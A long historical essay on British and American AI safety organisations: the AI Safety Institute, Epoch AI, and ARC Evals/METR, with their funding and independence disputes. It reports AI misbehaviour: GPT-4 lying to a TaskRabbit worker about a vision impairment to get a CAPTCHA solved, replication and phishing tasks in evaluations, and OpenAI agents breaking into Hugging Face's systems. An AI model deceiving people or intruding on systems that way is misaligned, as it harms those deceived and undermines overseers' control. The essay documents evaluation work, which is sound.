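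In late October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. The summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. By February 2024 the Institute had started testing advanced models before release. techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that Chowdhury had already left.

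### The argument about influence

On the day of the second progress report, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit. The Citizens argued that private interests and effective altruism might lead the Taskforce to neglect the harm AI was already doing.

Much of the article was about personal connections. Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, was working at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. At the time he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens calculated that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped to plan the Taskforce's research, had received about $2.3 million from organisations linked to effective altruism, but did not say how much of it paid for research.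 Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a long Politico article about the United States published the same month, made a broader claim in a single sentence. It said that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

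The department did not reply when Byline Times asked how its rules on conflicts of interest worked in practice. The Taskforce had already stated that all its appointments would follow the department's normal policy, and Hogarth was responsible for managing his own conflicts. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico it was "misguided" to think the funder or its grantees were after money. He was answering questions about Washington. His objection also applies to London, but it does not address the critics' other worry, that sincere people with similar beliefs might all overlook the same problems.

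"Dominate" is too strong a word for the Taskforce's membership. The advisory board had seven initial members, including three national security officials and a family doctor. Christiano was the only one Byline Times tied to effective altruism, and the complaint about Clifford concerned industry. At most five of the eleven partners came from the community that worked on catastrophic AI risk, even counting RAND. The Taskforce also wrote no regulations.

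The critics had a better case about priorities. The government had chosen to concentrate on frontier AI, and the Taskforce's demonstrations at the summit covered misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Only harm to society clearly included problems people already faced, such as discrimination. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* thought the summit's programme left plenty of room for discussion in practice. Still, people who had spent years on catastrophic risk were well placed to advise a government that suddenly wanted to hear about it, and few others had expertise in testing for such dangers.

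### The two organisations up to 2026

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. By that December it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists Leung among the contributors. CLTR still works on AI and biosecurity from Whitehall, and the risks it describes now include the gradual handover of important decisions to AI. Neither testing nor advice had led to a frontier AI law by October 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the necessary infrastructure and its copyright law stood in the way. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). A lawyer Breese cited thought he was overstating the law, since a company that trains on unlicensed material usually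 risks a civil lawsuit, not a criminal charge. That month Narayan also complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

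## Epoch and the supply of data on AI trends, 2022

Advice on AI policy depends partly on how fast AI is advancing, and in early 2022 there was little public data on this. That April, seven researchers founded Epoch, now called Epoch AI, to track trends in AI and forecast where they would lead.

### Why the data got its own organisation

Jaime Sevilla became Epoch's director and Tamay Besiroglu its associate director. The other founders were Marius Hobbhahn, Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho, Edu Roldán and Lennart Heim, who was also on GovAI's Policy Team. All the founders except Roldán had already worked together on *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), a study of the computing power that developers use to train AI models. They published it in February, while they were spread across five universities and GovAI.

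Earlier estimates of growth in training compute had differed widely. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, writing for OpenAI, used 15 systems to estimate that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Three years later Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and found that growth had slowed to a doubling time of more than two years. Compute would grow more than elevenfold in a year at the first rate, but by less than half at the second.

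In its founding announcement, Epoch AI said it wanted to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought grant-makers, policymakers and technical researchers needed to know this, and it hoped to build a field of AI forecasting with shared data and tools. Sevilla gave a further reason in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), saying that most information about AI stays with a few people who work closely on it, while officials, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. A single paper would not have solved that problem for long, because its data would soon have been out of date.

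Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor and helped to run it. The first large grant was $1,960,000 in June 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. Within a year, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*. It was then seeking $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended another $6.9 million in April 2023.

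### How Epoch estimates training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some developers publish the figure. When they do not, Epoch has two main ways of estimating it.

The first is to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so each token costs six operations per parameter in all:

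training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, a figure that also appears in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*. GPT-3's estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. The rule assumes that the model uses every parameter on every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, Epoch counts only the active ones.

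The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. It is well below 100%, mainly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% for large language models, and cites a study that found about 25% for GPT-3.

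The estimate of GPT-3's training compute depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, each with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. At 25% utilisation, one chip performs 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a day, so training GPT-3 would have taken about 117,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for nearly 12 days. Someone who knew only the number of chip-days and assumed 30% utilisation would estimate 3.8 × 10²³ operations, a fifth too many. Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because that avoids guessing the utilisation.

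An error of a fifth is small for this data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three grades of confidence for compute estimates, each with a 90% interval. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. If a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch may infer a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It warns researchers not to use those estimates to study how compute affects test scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

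The database is therefore least reliable for models whose developers disclose the least, including some of the most capable. It is more reliable for long-term trends, because compute has grown by so many factors of ten that a threefold error in the estimate for one model hardly changes the slope.

### How fast training compute has grown

Sevilla and his co-authors collected 123 milestone systems and plotted 121 of them, dating from 1952 to 2022. They divided the history into three trends.

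| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| September 2015–2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly as fast as chips improved. Growth then sped up as researchers adopted deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Starting in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, a few large companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than usual. Sevilla and colleagues thought the earlier studies had disagreed because they used few systems and mixed these larger models with ordinary ones.

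The split between regular and large systems is the least secure part of the paper. The researchers first chose the large systems by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that justified the choice. They said other interpretations were possible and that the slower growth among large systems might be noise in a sample of 16.

Later figures support that caution. In May 2024 Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth in training compute as four- to fivefold a year, both for notable models in general and for the most compute-intensive ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A doubling time of 9.9 months would have meant growth of only 2.3-fold a year. The comparison is inexact because the 2022 group included systems that were not language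 models.

Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold for the current trend. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1,600 times the estimate for GPT-3.

Epoch now tracks chips, data centres and spending as well. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training compute keeps growing twice as fast, the largest training runs will probably need a rising share of the world's chips. That share cannot rise for ever, though Epoch expects the main trends it tracks to last until 2030.

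### Who used the data

By the time Epoch announced itself, its founders' compute data had already appeared in *The Economist*, on Our World in Data and at the OECD. The Stanford-based AI Index later worked with Epoch on a report about the cost of developing AI. Epoch AI's funding page also lists consultations for government clients, including Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024–25 and the EU's AI Office in 2026.

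The other clients on that page include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with investment firms and an electricity research institute. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* advertises data collection, custom tests of AI models and retainers with answers within 24 hours. Some clients receive private reports, but Epoch prefers projects it can publish. It says profits from this work subsidise its public research.

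### The claim of neutrality

Epoch stays near the foundational end of Clarke's spectrum and does not develop policy, make policy recommendations or lobby. It calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for the world, though its staff may give their own opinions.

In practice, the boundary between supplying data and advocating policy is narrow. Some governments have used training compute to decide which models a rule covers. Epoch says it might estimate how many developers a given threshold would affect, and point out that a government would have to raise the threshold over time to keep that number small. This is a conditional statement of fact, but a company that wants a higher threshold could quote it to legislators, as could a campaigner who wants the rule to cover more companies.

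Which models are counted can also affect policy. Epoch AI has projected how many notable models will exceed various training compute thresholds up to 2030. It warns that for a threshold far below the frontier, such as 10²³ operations, the total number of published models could easily be four times higher, because its database leaves out most ordinary models. An official who missed that warning would badly underestimate how many models a rule at that threshold covers.

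Epoch also sells work to the companies whose models it measures, and it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It invests in them so that it would have more money if AI grows quickly, when its work would matter most. That is a sensible hedge, but it also means Epoch benefits when AI companies' shares rise. Epoch publishes its list of clients, leaving out some engagements under $30,000, and asks for full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Anyone can check much of its compute data because the database and methods are public, but its best-known benchmark was private.

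### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of new, very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. It kept the problems unpublished so that AI models could not learn the answers in training. Leading models solved less than 2% of them at first. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, and Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark for the first time.

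In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the discussion site LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had not known about OpenAI's funding (*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*). They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to send problems by email, while OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Fortune (2025) and other news outlets soon reported the complaint.

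Besiroglu replied that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but not which one. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but the contract had not stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was at fault for not doing so.

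One of critics' two main worries was that OpenAI's score might be inflated. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had not seen. Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that such a set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then explained that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems in this set but not their solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging "muddled" and argued that Epoch could no longer run the test Glazer had promised. Withholding the solutions gave some protection, but a company with the questions could still work out the answers.

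The other worry was that a company that owns a good test can run it on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, even if it never trains on the questions. Some commenters thought this would speed up AI development, and that contributors who hoped to help warn the world about dangerous AI had been misled. Another commenter expected the benefit of informing the public to outweigh any speed-up. OpenAI staff denied that FrontierMath had guided the development of o3.

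None of the critics showed that the 25% score was false, but trust in the test suffered because outsiders could not inspect it. Sevilla later conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' results. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them and name the funders before release. Epoch kept OpenAI as a client, and in 2026 OpenAI paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data.

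### The departure of staff to Mechanize

Besiroglu was at the centre of another dispute three months later, after he announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025 with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who had also worked at Epoch (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). The company would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI systems learn to do people's jobs. The three aimed to automate the economy fully, "as soon as possible", and noted that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. Their investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath.

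Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, called Besiroglu "a traitor". Fortune reported that others questioned Epoch's integrity, and that one saw the news as near-confirmation that its research contributed directly to the development of more capable AI.

Sevilla answered in June that Epoch was not a company incubator and that its staff held very different beliefs. Hobbhahn had left to found Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, while Besiroglu had left to automate work. Sevilla said Epoch might negotiate a fair price with former staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there. He had previously said that he personally favoured faster AI development.

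The departures are weak evidence that Epoch's figures were biased, since people with opposite hopes for AI can agree on how much compute a model used. They are better evidence that Epoch's skills were useful to AI developers. Developers can use tasks with automatically checked answers to train models as well as to measure them. Epoch accepts that many of its projects may advance AI, and says it chooses them because they improve public understanding.

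Epoch kept its main funder through both disputes. Open Philanthropy recommended $8.5 million in April 2025, the month of the Mechanize announcement. In October 2026, renamed Coefficient Giving, it gave Epoch $22.7 million, nearly as much as all its earlier grants to Epoch combined. It has supplied about 96% of the donations whose amounts Epoch lists.

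## ARC Evals becomes an independent evaluator, 2022–2023

Epoch could estimate how much computing power a company had used to train a model, but not whether the model was dangerous. Finding that out requires model evaluation, or testing what a model can do and what it tends to do. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group in Berkeley, started a team for this work. The team was called ARC Evals until December 2023, when it became a separate nonprofit named METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

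### A testing team inside a theory group

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 after several years at OpenAI. By July 2022 it had received a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's entry on ARC. Its researchers worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. For example, they looked for ways to make a model's answers accurately reflect what it has learned when nobody can check them.

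Christiano hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, to find out how close real models were to being dangerous. Her team concentrated on the risk that an AI system might seize power on its own. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes said they focused on this risk because such a system could do damage without a person deciding to use it each time, a requirement that limits the damage from most technologies.

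The team needed a warning sign that would appear well before an AI takeover. It chose autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to another server, earn the money to pay for that server and keep running, assuming nobody tried to stop it.

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes described how the team designs its tests. The researchers begin with a story of how something very bad could happen. They work out what the model would have to do in that story, then write tasks that a computer can run repeatedly. They lose some realism at each step. For instance, they cannot ask a model to commit a real crime, and the most realistic tasks would run for weeks, so they mostly use shorter ones. Unlike these tests, an ordinary benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions that wasn't designed around a particular danger.

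### What OpenAI let the team test

OpenAI gave the team access to several versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023, and Anthropic let the team test its model, Claude. ARC published its account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), on 17 March.

A typical task was to take a credit card and set up a server running a copy of the model. The researchers told the model which tools it had, watched where it failed and considered whether it would have succeeded with slightly different tools. If so, they supplied those tools and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser and followed its instructions to click on things or describe a page. Sometimes a person also chose the best of several answers, or corrected one kind of mistake to see whether the model could continue.

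In one episode that became famous, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The model came up with the lie, but it could not have carried out the whole exchange alone because it depended on a person to operate the browser.

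OpenAI reported in its system card, the safety document it released with the model, that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating by itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. In one failure, its plan for a phishing scam, which tricks people into giving away passwords or other information, had the steps in the wrong order. The email would be sent before the fake website it linked to had been built. Barnes wrote at the time that current systems were not capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly.

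The team could not test the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. It also could not fine-tune GPT-4, meaning train it further on examples of a task. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and a model may respond that it cannot do a task when it can. Fine-tuning can remove these obstacles, and the researchers' manual corrections were a rough substitute. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would have to fine-tune the final model before anyone could reach "a reliable judgment" of the risk.

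The result therefore applied only to earlier versions of GPT-4 with limited help. Later experience made it more credible. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that the team had predicted how often other people would get GPT-4 to do things the team had thought impossible, and that this had happened less often than predicted.

### The study of 12 tasks

Later in 2023 the team published a fuller study of agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act. The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude. Each could run commands, plan by writing out its reasoning and divide a task into smaller steps.

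The researchers gave these agents 12 tasks related to autonomous replication. An easy one was to find information in a computer's files. One of the hardest was a complete phishing attack, in which the agent had to research the target and create the fake website. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

The study was better evidence about the agents it tested than about later ones. According to the study, its results could not rule out autonomous replication by the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests during training. It used only 12 tasks, so a few improvements to the software around a model could have changed the overall result.

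Publishing the study could also help people build dangerous agents, as ARC Evals acknowledged. The creator of Auto-GPT, a popular program that lets a language model break a goal into subtasks and pursue them, had said that a description of this kind of work inspired him. The team published anyway because it wanted society to be able to recognise dangerous models before they could do catastrophic damage.

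Models have since moved far beyond these results. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about 180 times as long. An early version of Claude Mythos later reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

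These are mostly software tasks, so the figures do not directly measure whether a model could replicate itself. But agents can now do some of what the 2023 agents could not. METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI systems would probably do one day. It has removed that item and explains in a footnote that AI systems can now do it.

### Why the team left ARC

ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December that it was becoming METR, a standalone nonprofit. METR's *Updates* describes the time at ARC as an "incubation period". The team had grown during that time and now needed different things from ARC.

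ARC Evals needed more kinds of staff than a theory group, which can make progress with a few mathematically minded researchers. Testing takes engineers to build the tasks, people to try them out and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity. Barnes told Filan that making a good test involves "a lot of schlep", mainly organising people and checking for faults. In one trial, a research engineer from Anthropic scored zero after spending all the time on an ambitious approach that failed. Since even an expert can score zero, a zero does not prove that a model lacks the ability, so the team had to try each task on several people.

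Testing also costs more, since a single realistic attempt at a long task could use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing. ARC was probably poorly placed to pay for this, particularly after it returned a grant from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The two teams differed most in their relations with AI companies. Christiano's theorists could work without a company's permission, but Barnes's team needed access to unreleased models and had to sign confidentiality agreements to get it. Her team also needed rules for its own experiments, since it might train a model to misbehave to see whether this was possible. In June 2023 Barnes was forming a safety oversight board that the team would have to convince before running its experiments.

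ARC could have kept both teams, but its theorists had little to gain from sharing responsibility for confidential work with companies. Separation also gave the evaluators their own board and donors, just as governments were starting to want AI evaluations. The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce had named ARC Evals as a partner less than two weeks before the announcement.

### Responsible scaling policies

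On 26 September 2023, a week after announcing the separation, ARC Evals published a description of responsible scaling policies. An AI company that adopts such a policy states in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous under its current safeguards, and promises to test its models as they improve. If a model comes close to having those abilities, the company must strengthen its safeguards or pause development.

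A company might decide that its security is too weak to protect a model that could replicate itself. It would then test for that ability at intervals during training. If the tests found it, the company would stop making the model more capable until its security was good enough.

Barnes had already argued in June that a company should have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, not only before releasing one, because using a model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone. She also wanted companies to scale up in fairly small steps, with a test at each, instead of increasing training compute a hundredfold at once.

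This was policy development for companies, not lobbying. The group also advised government agencies, beginning in June 2023 with a response to a US Department of Commerce inquiry on AI accountability.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its description of the idea, so both organisations must already have been working on it. OpenAI published its similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By February 2025 METR also listed policies from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and the Emirati company G42. METR says it prototyped the approach and that many developers have adopted policies built on it.

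Few proposals from this community spread so quickly, partly because each company could write its own version. A company chooses its own limits, usually runs the tests itself, and can change the policy when the limits become inconvenient. The 2023 study also showed that dangerous abilities are hard to rule out, so a company could follow its policy exactly and still miss one.

### METR's statements on auditing and payment

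Outside checks could make such promises more reliable, and some people thought METR was already providing them. In a statement on its role, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It called its tests of those models "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations". Confidentiality agreements covered the work, and METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. The companies were not formally expected to use the findings when deciding whether to release a model. METR also said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

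The confusion was understandable, because in March 2023 Barnes had written that ARC was working with the companies "as a third-party evaluator". METR now said its top priority was the science of evaluation. It wanted to design tests that governments, companies or other evaluators could run, and it would consider doing more third-party evaluations itself if companies gave it enough access.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free access to models and credits for running them, which it calls "significant free tokens". Most of its money comes from donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

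Apollo Research, the second evaluator founded in 2023, took a different position on payment. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founders, started it in London to study whether AI models might deceive the people who oversee them. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argued that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work" and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Payment lets an evaluator grow without finding more donors, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to keep its customers happy.

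Although METR refuses payment, it still needs companies' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 sets of model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can also test a commercial model after its release, but it needs the company's agreement to access an unreleased one.

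### METR's growth and its work inside AI companies

METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, of which about $17 million was for METR. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million more in commitments over the previous six months. Barnes became head of research in April 2024, when Emma Abele took over as executive director.

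Meanwhile, METR did less of its work around model releases. In January 2025 it argued that testing before release was not enough to manage AI risk, because a model could be dangerous while only the company that developed it was using it. METR began to review reports in which companies argue that their models pose little risk. It published five reviews from October 2025 to November 2026, all of reports by Anthropic.

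In May 2026 METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI automating research and development. It released both the original review and an updated version, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and explained how the two differed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, whereas in 2023 METR had been unable to test the final version of GPT-4. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

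The closest arrangement yet began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to employees' and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six people equipment and workspace but could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

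Apollo wants to do similar work. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argued that testing the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Closer access made METR's independence more important. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) concluded that it is not. Gyges pointed out that Anthropic had thousands of employees, while METR had told the press it had about 35. Tokens are the main product that AI companies sell, so accepting free ones is a form of support even if METR takes no cash. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

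Gyges's most serious objection concerned METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR had disclosed that some staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspected the donors had always meant this money for METR but admitted having no proof.

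Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticised the rules themselves. METR uses a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, which asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who has just left the company, or who is hoping to join it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gave two examples from METR:

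- Tom Cunningham joined METR from OpenAI and was credited in the 2026 report that covered OpenAI, but the checklist did not show his recent employment.
- One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's progress.

Bak-Coleman could cite the job talks because METR disclosed them. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding but does not remove the incentive. Scientific journals commonly ask about interests from the past few years, and METR could close this gap by disclosing the same, without losing any access.

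The critics showed that METR lacks much of what makes a financial auditor independent, above all a legal right to remain, but they did not show that it had changed a result to please a company. METR had already conceded the main point about its 2023 work when it said it was not an auditor. The main remaining disagreement is about comparisons between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, like the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew in September 2026. METR's people can now see much of what a supervisor would see, but they cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

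Anthropic, which also pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, has acknowledged part of the problem. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better.

### The Hugging Face incident and the Senate

In July 2026, three months before Anthropic announced METR's new access, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names the researchers as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. Cotra had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy and advised GovAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had said openly that its review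 would be brief and would answer a specific set of questions, not fully investigate the causes.

On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Testimony like this can influence legislation, but US tax law does not count technical advice as lobbying if a committee has requested it in writing. Hobbhahn has also testified to the Senate, on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

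OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the September hearing, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley wanted AI developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wanted a public investigator as well. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could work with outside experts such as METR.

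## Who paid, and what the collapse of FTX changed, 2022

GovAI, Epoch and ARC all received grants from Open Philanthropy in 2021 or 2022. In early 2022 the FTX Future Fund, whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a second very large donor. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the field again depended mostly on one funder.

### Why Open Philanthropy held back from policy goals

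Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other donors were interested, according to Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, explained his thinking in 2020 in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, citing a success from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations paid for a task force on the fate of its weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on their findings, then helped draft a law that led to the dismantling of more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

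A foundation can repeat that only if it knows which law it wants, and Muehlhauser did not know. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) = 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000. A funder that requires a minimum return per dollar might accept the first grant and reject the second, although both are equally likely to succeed.

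He therefore paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, including GovAI's, and for scholarships and careers advice. He also funded training and advice for officials, such as the Wilson Center's seminars on AI for congressional staff. Open Philanthropy did support advocacy for a few goals it felt sure about, such as raising awareness of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system is safe.

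Muehlhauser was more candid with effective altruists in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, published in July 2021. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he had found very little agreement on what to aim for, or even on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk. He was also struggling to spend money as fast as he wanted. He guessed that only a few thousand people were primarily longtermists, who give special moral weight to the very long-term future, and few of those had the right skills. Most of his grants went to people who did not share this outlook, but he found it hard to define research projects that they could do and that would settle his questions.

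He advised people to build a career and wait. He expected many of the most important decisions to come during an "AI crunch time". If this came before 2100, he thought it would most likely start between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. People who had earned credibility in government or at an AI company could then use it.

This reasoning helps to explain which organisations could grow in 2021 and 2022. The largest funder did not yet know which policies to support, so it had less reason to fund lobbying groups than fellowship programmes or databases of AI trends, which are useful under almost any view of the right policy.

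### The first list of policy proposals

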